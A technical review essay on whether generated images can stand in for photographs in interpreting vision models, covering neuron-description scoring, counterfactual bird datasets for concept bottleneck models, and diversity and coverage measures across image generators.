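Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs and a method describes it as a "husky" neuron. Every generated husky activates it and most control photographs don't, so the AUC will be close to 1, even though the description leaves out other breeds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for this weakness. The test deleted half of the correct labels in a dataset at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, and checked whether the score noticeably dropped. The target was a drop for more than 90% of neurons. The version of AUC that CoSy uses dropped for 53%, and MAD for 60%.

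The weakness is hard to avoid with generated images. The researcher knows which images came from the prompt "husky", but some of the control photographs may contain unlabeled huskies. AUC and MAD suit this situation because a few missing labels barely affect them, but for the same reason they barely change when a description is too narrow. As one remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images to test whether the thing described activates the neuron, and photographs to test whether the images that activate the neuron fit the description.

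Another risk is that a method will be tuned to the image generator used to test it. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose descriptions of a neuron and SDXL to draw each one. They keep the descriptions whose images activate the neuron most, and repeat this for ten rounds. CoSy then scores the best description, also with SDXL. To measure how much the shared generator helped, they switched LINE to another generator, FLUX, and kept SDXL in CoSy. The average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and the MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. Both were still well above the older methods, the best of which averaged 0.84 and 2.74.

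They also tested on photographs, correlating each neuron's activation with another model's estimate of how well each photograph fits the description. The average correlation was 0.047 with SDXL and 0.046 with FLUX, so the choice of generator made almost no difference in this test. But these correlations are tiny next to an AUC of 0.95. Part of this gap is expected, because most photographs don't contain the concept and the estimates still vary among them.

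The effect of the ten rounds of refinement is more worrying, because most of the improvement on generated images didn't carry over to photographs, at least as measured by the correlation. Picking the best description from the starting list of ImageNet classes, without refinement, gave an AUC of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.045. Refinement raised the AUC to 0.95 but the correlation only to 0.047, and on the two transformer networks the correlation fell slightly. This is a good reason to follow *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which scores neuron descriptions on generated images and adds a separate check on real ones.

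### Birds with one feature changed

CoSy uses generated images because suitable photographs are hard to collect, while SUB uses them because suitable photographs mostly don't exist. SUB tests *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named attributes, such as "blue crown" or "striped breast", and then predict the class from those attributes. These models are appealing because a person can read the attributes and see why the model chose a class. But the model might recognise a blue jay first and then list whatever attributes blue jays have. Ordinary photographs can't show which of these the model is doing, because blue jays do have blue crowns. Nicolson and colleagues' red triangles posed the same problem.

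*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) breaks the link by changing one attribute at a time. It starts from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes. When prompted directly for a blue jay with a yellow crown, FLUX tended to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore developed Tied Diffusion Guidance, which generates two images at the same time from the same starting noise. One prompt asks for the blue jay with a yellow crown, and the other asks for any bird with a yellow crown, which is much easier to generate. For a change of pattern or shape, the second prompt names a kind of bird that has the feature, such as a song sparrow for a striped breast.

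At each denoising step, FLUX makes a prediction for both images. Where the two predictions are close, the method replaces both with their average, and elsewhere each image keeps its own. The share of the image that counts as close, η, shrinks over time:

η = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))^k

The variable t runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished picture. Averaging is complete above t_max and stops below t_min. For colours, Bader and colleagues set t_max to 0.9, t_min to 0.2 and k to 10. At t = 0.8, η has already fallen to about 0.21. The two images therefore share their early steps but soon separate, so the blue jay can pick up the yellow crown early and still look like a blue jay. The researchers discard the other image.

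Checking the results took more work than generating them:

- They kept 33 species for which a classifier trained on CUB recognised all 20 ordinary FLUX images, and 45 attributes that a model for answering questions about images could identify reliably. This gave 1,485 combinations.
- For each combination they generated 500 images, removed those in which the question-answering model didn't find the new attribute, and kept the 50 in which it was most confident. Combinations with fewer than 50 usable images dropped out, which left 831.
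- Volunteers looked at 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues dropped attributes that were visible less than 90% of the time, as well as combinations that had changed too much or that already had the attribute.

The final dataset has 768 combinations of 50 images each, or 38,400 images, with 32 new attributes. Judging by the volunteers' ratings, 98.9% of the labels are correct for the 17 attributes that bottleneck models usually learn. The labels on the photographs are much less consistent. When CUB lists one of these attributes for a species, annotators had marked it in only 57.5% of that species' photographs. Hidden body parts and natural variation explain some of this, but it still counts in favour of generated images that somebody has checked.

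The bottleneck models did badly on SUB. A standard one, with its attribute predictor trained separately, was right about these attributes 95.9% of the time on CUB photographs but detected the new attribute in only 40.8% of SUB images. The best model, a variant called a concept embedding model, detected it in 45.7% of images, while people detected it in 94.0%.

Bader and colleagues point out that every bottleneck model did worse than chance, which they put at 50%. This is less strange than it sounds, because most birds lack most attributes, so a model learns to predict that an attribute is absent unless there is good evidence for it. One model detected the new attribute in 0.39% of images and never reported the old one, which suggests that it predicts almost every attribute to be absent. The results for the old attribute are more informative, because the standard model still reported it in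 48.4% of the images, although it was no longer there.

Models that match images with text, such as CLIP, chose one option from a list. They picked the new attribute in 39% to 47% of images and the old one in 18% to 27%. Random guessing would be right 9.3% of the time.

### Whether a failure on SUB lies in the model or the image

Wrong labels can't explain much of this. People looking at the same pictures named the new attribute 94% of the time, and the filtering favoured the clearest cases.

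But a picture that is clear to a person can still be hard for a network trained on photographs. SUB images differ from CUB photographs because they show new combinations and because they are generated, and the drop from 95.9% to 40.8% includes the effects of both. CoSy's controls have the same problem, and the remedy is similar. A researcher could use the same tied procedure to generate the same species with their normal attributes, then test the same model on them. If it did nearly as well as on photographs, the new combinations would account for the drop. Evidence from the selection of species suggests it might, because a classifier trained on CUB recognised ordinary FLUX images of all 33. But that was a different network, it named species instead of attributes, and its images hadn't gone through the tied procedure.

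The change can also alter the rest of the bird. Volunteers judged whether each bird still looked like its species. It did more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, but more than 90% of the time for only 10. Bader and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter much as long as the new attribute is present, which is right for testing whether a model can detect a yellow crown. It matters more for their explanation that models infer the attributes from the species, because a model has little basis for listing a blue jay's attributes when the bird no longer resembles one. Repeating the analysis on the 10 species whose images were most often judged faithful would be an easy way to test this.

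The kind of mistake suggests that much of the fault lies in the models. Unfamiliar textures would probably cause varied errors, whereas a model that infers attributes from the species should keep reporting the attribute that was removed. The standard bottleneck model did this in nearly half the images, and the models that match images with text did it two to three times as often as chance. How much of the drop this accounts for is still unclear. Photographs of real birds with abnormal plumage, such as blackbirds with white patches, could help. Even a few dozen would show whether the same models also report the usual colour when the unusual bird is real.

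## The case for photographs as the standard

Bader and colleagues would need photographs of real birds to answer the questions their generated birds left open. People who treat photographs as the standard expect that most results from synthetic images will also need photographs to settle them. A model that identifies birds for hikers will receive photographs, so an explanation of how it works has to hold for photographs. They also point out that generators learned what birds look like from photographs.

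The second point has a mathematical version. Write W for the facts about the world, P for the photographs in a generator's training data, and G for the images it generates. If the world affects G only through P, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(W; G) ≤ I(W; P)

where I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The generator can lose information about huskies but can't add any. If every training photograph cut off the dogs' paws, the number of toes in a generated picture would be a guess.

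The theorem is less decisive than it sounds because P is the whole training collection, often billions of images, while a researcher who turns to a generator may have only a few hundred photographs of the subject, or none. The generated images may well carry more information than that small set. The theorem is also not an objection to generating a blue jay with a yellow crown, because nobody uses that picture as evidence about real blue jays. Experiments are needed to measure how much information a generator loses in practice.

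### Photographs from the generator's own training data

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) ran a very direct comparison in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, though with a generator that is now old. Earlier work had found that a model trained on generated images could beat one trained on a much larger collection of photographs. But only the generated images had been made to match the subjects of the test, so it was unclear how much of the benefit came from the generator and how much from having relevant pictures.

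Geng and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its training data, two billion captioned images called LAION-2B, was public. They built two training sets for each test. For the first, they used a language model to write captions mentioning each class and Stable Diffusion to generate images from those captions. For the second, they searched LAION-2B for existing images of the class, either by finding its name in the captions or by finding close matches with CLIP. In both sets, they kept the 30% of images in each class that CLIP matched best with the class name. Then they fine-tuned the same CLIP model on each set.

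Both sets go back to the same two billion images and show the right subjects, so the main remaining difference is that one passed through a generator. If generation adds something useful, that set should train the better model. (The match isn't perfect, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder had learned from other data, but this should have helped the generated set if anything.)

The retrieved images did at least as well as the generated ones on all five tests, which covered ImageNet, textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. Generated images helped most with aircraft. A probe on the original model's embeddings classified aircraft by type with 64.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, and fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved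 set made the model worse.

Some of the reasons were visible in the images. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had some other arrangement. To separate such content errors from the generator's typical blurring, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. With moderate noise, an aircraft keeps the right engines but picks up the generator's visual flaws. Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, so the visual flaws matter. But even heavily treated photographs trained better models than images generated from scratch, so content errors matter too. On ImageNet, where many classes are broader, accuracy hardly fell until the noise was fairly strong. Huskies and wolves also differ in details, so tests that compare them may be as sensitive to the generator's flaws as the aircraft tests were.

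CLIP scores did not reveal the problem. After filtering, the generated images matched their class names better on average than the retrieved images, although models trained on them performed worse. Three visibly wrong images of "flutes" scored between 0.263 and 0.285, while a retrieved image needed only 0.249 to rank in the top 30%. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with the text encoder from a CLIP model, so its images may score especially well with CLIP. The CLIP scores used to choose CoSy's prompt are probably less affected, because they compare generated images with photographs instead of text.

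These results concern training, where the images have to teach the model what an A320 looks like. Test images only have to activate what the model already knows about A320s, and a picture with an extra engine may do that well enough. The 14-point gap on aircraft therefore does not measure how wrong an explanation based on generated images would be. But if a researcher wants to know whether a model recognises A320s by their engines, pictures with the wrong engines are useless.

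*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that models trained on images from newer generators are still far less accurate on photographs than a model trained on ImageNet.

### Photographs recreated by current generators

A more recent experiment, reported in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026), matched the content of synthetic images and photographs much more closely. It used 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A language model that accepts images described each photograph, and four current generators produced images from the descriptions. Three recreated the whole set, and the fourth, which was expensive to run, recreated 1,000 images. Many looked photorealistic, but a classifier could tell the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly.

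If two sets of images don't overlap, how a model behaves on one doesn't logically constrain how it behaves on the other. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a model on generated images with correct labels and photographs with swapped labels. It misclassified 99.25% of photographs but at most 0.5% of generated images, so testing it only on generated images would have made it look excellent.

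Odunlami and colleagues admit that nobody would train such a model by accident. They also trained 90 ordinary networks on generated images alone and found that those with more errors on generated images usually had more errors on photographs. For the generator with the strongest relationship, the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on photographs. These networks are a better guide to what usually happens than the theorem, which describes what could happen.

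Interpretability research usually reverses the roles by showing generated images to a model trained on photographs, but the same logic applies. Training on photographs doesn't determine how a model will treat images that differ from all of them. But a classifier trained to detect generated images will use any trace of the generator, including traces that the tested model ignores. The nearly perfect separation therefore shows that the images differ, but not whether the difference affects the tested model.

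### Predicting what activates a unit

Some evidence concerns explanations themselves, but it comes from another kind of synthetic image, the *optimised image*. To make one, a researcher adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make a chosen unit of a network increasingly active. The result is often a strange pattern of textures and object parts, which researchers use as a picture of what the unit responds to.

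Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether optimised images or photographs better help people predict what activates a unit. Ten participants saw nine example images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images as examples and 92% with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs. In a second experiment, participants who saw only one strongly activating example were right 73% of the time with photographs and about 65% with optimised images.

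Each optimised image shows an extreme case for a single unit rather than an example of a class, and it would not pass for a photograph, so the result bears only indirectly on generated classes. The task also favoured photographs, because people were choosing between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that an explanation is meant to describe how units behave on natural images. That seems right for most uses, but it means the study measured how well examples predict behaviour on photographs, which is easier to do with other photographs. A more relevant comparison would replace the optimised images with generated pictures of named things, like those in CoSy.

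### Which photographs?

The best objection to using photographs as the standard is that they don't give a single answer. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They explained it twice with the same methods but changed the *probe dataset*, the set of images on which researchers record a model's activations in order to explain it. They used ADE20k and Pascal, two collections of photographs with labelled objects.

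One of the methods, NetDissect, compares the parts of the images where a neuron is active with the parts that show each labelled concept:

score = (area where both occur) / (area where at least one occurs)

The neuron gets the label of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. Of the 123 neurons that passed this threshold with both collections, 69 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

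Having several meanings could explain the differing labels for only a few of the 69 neurons. A neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses could get either label, depending on which the collection shows more often, but both concepts should then score above the method's threshold of 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked both labels for each neuron and found that this was true of only 7.

This check could miss a few cases, because the score also depends on how common a concept is. Suppose a neuron is active over 1% of the total image area in a collection, and horses fill 0.03% of that total. Even if the neuron responds to every horse, the "horse" score can't exceed 0.03. However many cases the check misses, a researcher with only one collection would have seen one label for neuron 239 and no sign that another was possible.

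The concept activation vectors (CAVs) also differed between the two collections. For 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", the researchers trained one CAV on each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was below 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, quite different directions can separate the same images, so low similarity doesn't prove that the two CAVs would lead to different explanations. It does mean that the direction found for "rock" depends on the photographs used to train it.

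The collections differ even in images that share a label, such as "bedroom". Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

A neuron's label also depends partly on chance. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure this by drawing 100 random samples from a probe dataset, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed. They label the neuron on every sample and report enough of the most frequent labels to cover at least 95 of the 100 results. A neuron with one label in its list is more trustworthy than a neuron with ten. But a neuron could be labeled "pool table" on every sample of ADE20k and still be labeled "horse" on Pascal, because resampling a dataset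 adds no new images.

More than half the neuron labels changed between two sets of photographs, so if a similar share changed between photographs and generated images, that would not by itself show a fault in the generator. Anyone comparing generated images with photographs needs a second set of photographs to measure how much the labels normally change.

People who favour photographs can reply that the standard should be photographs like the ones the model learned from, or will meet in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend photographs like the training data and offer a way to measure the resemblance. They retrained the last layer of the scene network on each collection to imitate the original network's answers. The retrained copy agreed with the original 75.7% of the time on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is the closer match, but not a very close one. This reply answers the objection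 well, but people who make it must give up the idea that an image is a suitable test simply because it came from a camera. Researchers could run the same measurement on generated scenes, which might match the training data more closely than Pascal does.

### Images unlike any in the collection

Vision scientists also warn that even an enormous set of photographs can be too uniform. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains brain scans of eight people looking at more than 70,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Researchers use it to build models that predict brain activity from an image, and usually test them on photographs held back from the same collection. A model can therefore do well on the test without capturing how the brain responds to other kinds of images.

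Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, therefore scanned the same eight people while they looked at 284 controlled images, creating a dataset called NSD-synthetic. The images included noise, spiral gratings, single words, line drawings and upside-down scenes, along with a few ordinary scenes. The researchers used only the photographs to fit a model that predicted activity at each point of the brain's surface from the activations of a vision network. The model's predictions were less accurate on the controlled images, even after the researchers allowed for noise in the scans.

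The controlled images also showed differences between models that the photographs had not. One comparison used two networks with the same architecture, one trained with class labels and the other without. On photographs, the network trained with labels predicted higher visual areas better and the other predicted lower areas better, by at most about 5 percentage points of the variation that a model could explain. On the controlled images, the network trained without labels predicted both better, by up to 10 points.

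The second result is not necessarily the true one. Photographs are the better guide for predicting responses to everyday scenes, but a theory of how the visual system works should also hold for gratings, which photographs alone would never have tested. Most of the study's 284 images are simple patterns that mainly drive the early stages of vision, and none of the sets corresponds to a class such as a dog breed. The study is a strong argument for adding controlled images to photographs, but it provides little evidence about replacing photographed huskies with generated ones.

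Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, argues that the choice between natural and artificial images is less stark than it looks. Researchers on both sides want to use images that engage the visual system's normal mechanisms, and to learn how it responds to a wide range of inputs. The mathematical properties of sine waves and random noise are known exactly, but neurons deep in the visual system respond to so few patterns that random noise will practically never contain one. Photographs are much more likely to activate these neurons, but nobody has a full mathematical description of them.

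Victor places computed images in between because their properties follow from the rules that generate them, and those rules are simpler than the processes behind a real scene. For example, some algorithms for drawing textures guarantee that the result is as random as their local rules allow, and researchers can use that fact without a formula for the finished image. A similar argument explains why the strength of a pattern in photographs falls with the square of its fineness. This follows from the observation that a step forward into a natural scene gives another natural scene. But images with only that property don't look natural at all, so much of the description is still missing.

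Synthetic images between these two extremes vary widely, however. A mathematician can derive the properties of a texture algorithm's images from its few explicit rules, but nobody can tell from a text-to-image generator's billions of learned parameters whether its huskies will have the right muzzles. The rendered birds of Hesse and colleagues therefore belong much nearer to the sine waves, and generated images much nearer to photographs.

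## Whether generated classes vary as much as real ones

Generated images of huskies may be too alike, which can distort a result even if each image is accurate.

Suppose a tested model places huskies and wolves along a single axis. Huskies average 0, wolves average 2, the two are equally common, and each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best probe puts its boundary at 1, halfway between the means, and scores

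accuracy = Φ(1/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying below the point z standard deviations above its mean. If photographs have σ = 1, the probe is right 84.1% of the time. Now suppose a generator produces the same average husky and the same average wolf with half the spread. With σ = 0.5, accuracy rises to 97.7%. The means haven't moved and the tested model is the same, but the probe makes about a seventh as many errors. A researcher who used only generated images would think the model separates the two animals much better than it does. Comparing centroids wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are still 2 apart.

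A probe trained on these narrow classes would still put its boundary in the right place, unless the generator also tends to produce extreme wolves. If generated wolves average 3 instead of 2, the boundary moves to 1.5, and the probe scores 99.9% on generated images but 81.2% on photographs.

Some direct evidence suggests that generated classes vary less than real ones. *Forte* (2024) compares images of golden retrievers in CLIP's embedding space and finds that photographs are the most spread out and images generated from the class name alone are the least. *BLENDER* (2026) reports a similar result for plain prompts. The generated images are closer to the typical image of their class than real ones are, and their distance from it varies less.

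### Thirteen generators and 200 classes

*When Pretty Isn't Useful*, by Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, describes a much larger test. They used thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025 to produce 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the prompt. They trained a separate ResNet-50 classifier on each generator's 100,000 images and tested it on ImageNet photographs and on new images from the same generator. A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of photographs scored 73.0% on photographs.

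| Generator | Year | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on its own generator's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (SD) 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SD 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo (distilled) | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| SD 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| SD 3.5 Large Turbo (distilled) | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
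| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| FLUX-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| FLUX-schnell (distilled) | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Qwen-Image differs sharply from SD 1.5. A classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures is nearly perfect on other Qwen-Image pictures but misclassifies nine out of ten photographs. Across all thirteen generators, the two accuracies have a rank correlation of about −0.77, so classifiers tend to do worse on photographs when the generated images they were trained on are easier to tell apart. Odunlami and colleagues found the opposite relationship when they compared many networks trained on the same generator's images. Both findings can be true, because accuracy on generated images may be a fair way to choose between models when the generator is fixed but a very bad way to choose a generator.

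Interpretability researchers usually work in the other direction, showing generated images to a model trained on photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested this and found that these models recognise generated images comparatively well. Most of the individual images are therefore acceptable examples of their class, but the set as a whole covers too little of it, as in the husky example. A model tested on such a set looks better than it is.

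Some of the failures on photographs probably come from ambiguous class names. One of the 200 classes is "brass", which in ImageNet means a memorial plaque, and another is "crane", which here means the machine. A generator that receives only the word may draw trumpets and birds. The classifier would then recognize more generated trumpets but fail on every plaque, however varied the trumpets were. But only a few class names are this ambiguous, so they can't explain much of the 88-point gap.

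### Density and coverage

To measure narrowness more directly, Adamkiewicz and colleagues used two scores that Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced. Both start by drawing a neighbourhood around every real image in an embedding space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. With N real images and M generated ones,

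density = (pairs in which a generated image lies in a real image's neighbourhood) / (k × M)

coverage = (real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood) / N

If four real husky images lie at positions 0, 1, 3 and 6 on a line and k = 1, their neighbourhoods run from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 1 to 5, and 3 to 9. Three generated images at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 all fall inside the first two neighbourhoods and outside the others. That makes six pairs of a generated image and a neighbourhood containing it, so density is 6/3 = 2. Coverage is only 2/4 = 0.5, because the generated images cluster where the real ones are closest together.

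If real and generated images came from the same distribution, the expected density would be exactly 1. Expected coverage would be about 0.97 for k = 5 and large samples of equal size.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues computed density and coverage with CLIP embeddings. Generators with low density and high coverage tended to train better classifiers. Many of the generators that trained poor classifiers had high density, which suggests that their images were crowded together. SDXL, Sana and SD 2.1 had low density and low coverage, which suggests instead that their images were unlike the photographs.

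These scores have known faults. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested density, coverage and ten similar measures on simple artificial data where the right behaviour was clear. Coverage passed the test in which whole clusters of data were missing, so it should detect that a husky set has no puppies. It failed when two normal distributions differed only in their standard deviation, which is how the photographs and the generated images differ in the husky example. Density responded to that difference but could climb to around 200 in high dimensions even when the data were no better. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve measures can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Ranking generators on equal numbers of images, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues did, is safer. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*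 (2025) proposes repairs, including limiting the size of the neighbourhoods and recalibrating the scores.

### Shape survives better than texture

Generated images can also lack variety in their fine detail. To find out which kinds of detail generators get wrong, Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated the training while limiting what the classifier could use. In one version, another model converted each picture into a depth map, which keeps shapes but removes colour and texture. A second version used a BagNet, a classifier that saw only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, large enough to show fur but not a whole dog. A third kept only coarse detail, and a fourth only fine detail. If generators get one kind of detail wrong, removing it should shrink the gap between training on generated images and training on photographs.

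The gap was much smaller for depth maps than for patches, and smaller for coarse detail than for fine detail. Generators get a dog's outline roughly right but reproduce its coat less accurately. Geng and colleagues had also traced part of their aircraft result to visual flaws of this kind. In interpretability tests, synthetic images will therefore provide nearly normal evidence to a model that recognises huskies by their outline, but not to one that relies on fur. Many convolutional networks tend to rely on texture.

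Converting between pixels and latents causes part of the damage. Adamkiewicz and colleagues encoded real photographs into latents and decoded them with the autoencoders from SD 1.5, SDXL and FLUX, then trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 73.0% to about 70%. With fine detail alone, it fell from 51.6% to between 37.1% and 37.7%. The loss was almost the same for the oldest and newest of the three, so compression helps explain why generated textures are poor but not why newer generators did worse.

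### What detailed captions repaired

The researchers also had a language model describe each training photograph in two or three sentences, and used the class name followed by that description as the prompt. Classifiers trained on the resulting images did better on photographs. Coverage rose and density fell, most of all for generators that had done badly with class names alone. These measurements suggest that the images became less compact, although the paper's introduction says captions made them more compact. Shapes and coarse detail improved, while texture and fine detail hardly did.

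Much of the added variety came from the captions. One golden retriever's caption supplied details such as a collar with a paw-print tag, falling snow and a low camera angle, so the generator didn't have to produce them unprompted. When the researchers used only 100 captions per class and made five images from each, the generators that benefited most from captions gained less from the extra images. The method therefore works best for someone who already has hundreds of photographs of the class, but researchers often use generators because they lack those photographs.

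The improvement also suggests that a class name alone may be an unfair prompt for a newer generator. If the generator was trained mostly on long captions, as Zeng and colleagues' was, a prompt as short as "golden retriever" is unlike most of its training data, and the generator may produce much the same picture each time.

### Are newer generators really getting worse?

Adamkiewicz and colleagues conclude that accuracy on photographs consistently declines with newer generators. The table clearly shows an overall decline, but there are exceptions. SD 2.1 did worse than the later SD 3.0, and Lumina 2.0 beat both Sana and FLUX-dev from the year before.

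Three of the four lowest scores belong to distilled generators, which their makers trained to work in a few steps. SDXL-Turbo scored 20 points lower than SDXL, although both date from 2023, so mixing distilled and ordinary generators confuses the effect of age with that of distillation. Without the distilled generators, the yearly averages still fall, from 45.5% to 30.5%, 29.6% and 17.3%, but the first rests on one generator and the last on two. The researchers found the same trend in object detection and segmentation with five of the generators, but they reused the same images, so those results can't rule out a problem with how they generated the images.

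The generation settings are the main reason for doubt. Every generator ran at a guidance scale of 2.0, and all except SDXL produced images of 512 × 512 pixels. Low guidance usually increases variety, so this setting did not obviously put any generator at a disadvantage. However, the same value does not have the same meaning for every generator. FLUX-dev takes the guidance scale as an input, because its developers trained it to imitate guided predictions directly. Several newer generators are also designed mainly for images of around 1024 × 1024 pixels, and generating only a quarter as many pixels may produce simpler scenes. Classifiers told their images apart easily, so the images were recognisable, but they may have been less varied than usual. SD 2.1 seems to have a different problem, since its classifier reached only 51.6% accuracy even on SD 2.1 images, which suggests muddled images more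 than a lack of variety within classes.

In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave generators prompts such as "A table in a living room" and had a question-answering model judge whether the tables were wooden, metal or glass. A score of 1 means an even mixture. At a guidance scale of 7.5, Stable Diffusion (SD) 2.1 scored 0.815, SD 3.5 Large 0.799 and FLUX.1-dev 0.785, so the newer generators were slightly less varied. Lowering the guidance scale of a generator developed at Meta from 7.5 to 2.0 raised its score from 0.802 to 0.839, a larger change than the difference between SD 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev.

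(An even mixture isn't the same as a realistic one, because most real tables probably are wooden. When Teotia and colleagues compared a generator with its own training photographs, the two leaned towards the same attributes, with a correlation of 0.85. Flying birds were an exception, fairly common in the photographs and rare in the generated images.)

A fairer comparison would test each generator at several settings and compare their best results. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) did this for four generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 still reached more variety than SDXL, and SDXL-Turbo reached considerably less than SDXL. So the older generators can still produce more variety when each is tested at a range of guidance scales, at least among generators from 2022 and 2023.

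*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about newer generators. Raters saw two sets of eight images, counted, for example, the different colours of apple in each, and then chose the more varied set. Across 86 pairs of object and attribute, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 were never significantly worse than the other generators, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 never significantly beat any. The study didn't include any early Stable Diffusion models, so it doesn't contradict the comparison with SD 1.5. Raters also judged only one named attribute at a time, so a set of apples could be rated as varied in colour even if every image showed one apple in the middle of a plain background. People apparently need a named attribute before they can agree on which set is more varied. In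 a pilot with sets of four images, raters gave the expected answer 82.5% of the time when told which attribute to consider, but only 30% of the time when they weren't.

*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) gives another reason not to treat low variety within classes as a fixed property of newer generators. It changes the sampling procedure, without retraining, to make images from FLUX, Qwen-Image and Sana more varied while barely changing how well they match the prompt. It seems safe to say that class names and these particular settings gave newer generators' classes too little variety. It is still unclear whether the generators themselves have become less capable of variety.

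### Finding out what is missing

A coverage score of 0.5 doesn't tell a researcher which half of the huskies is missing. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to name the missing things. They took 10,000 photographs and captions from the web collection LAION-5B and had SD 1.5, SD 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky each produce one image per caption. They ran all the images through a vision model called DINOv2 and then through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,000 features, of the archetypal kind that did well on Fel and colleagues' collages. For each feature k, they compared its average activity on generated images with its average on photographs:

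δ(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(real average − generated average))

A score of 0.5 means no difference. They call a feature suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9.

The generators suppressed features such as bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated others such as wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. Some problems, such as the missing white space, affected all four generators, while cooking pans were missing only from Kandinsky's images. The scores of SD 1.5 and SD 2.1 correlated at 0.82 with each other but only at about 0.4 to 0.5 with those of the other two generators, so switching to an unrelated generator would change many of the gaps. Rare features tended to have the largest gaps.

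A bird feeder might be missing from a generated image because the caption never mentioned it. To check, Bohacek and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts about bird feeders, then generated and inspected five images from each. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a feeder, and SD 1.5 succeeded. With shiny DVDs it was the other way round. This is convincing evidence that poor captions don't explain the absence of those two objects, but they could still explain the other suppressed features.

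The formula also makes it hard to detect when the generator omits rare features. If a feature's average activity on photographs is only 0.5 and the generator never draws it, δ is 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 0.38, well above the threshold of 0.1. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 images may be too few for rare concepts, but more images wouldn't solve this problem. A threshold based on the ratio of the two averages might solve it.

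They also point out that the method can find only what DINOv2 and the SAE represent. If DINOv2 barely distinguishes a husky's winter coat from its summer coat, a generator could leave out every summer coat without the method detecting it. The SAE learned its features from ImageNet, and those features may not suit web images, which include many documents and product shots. People then named the features by looking at examples.

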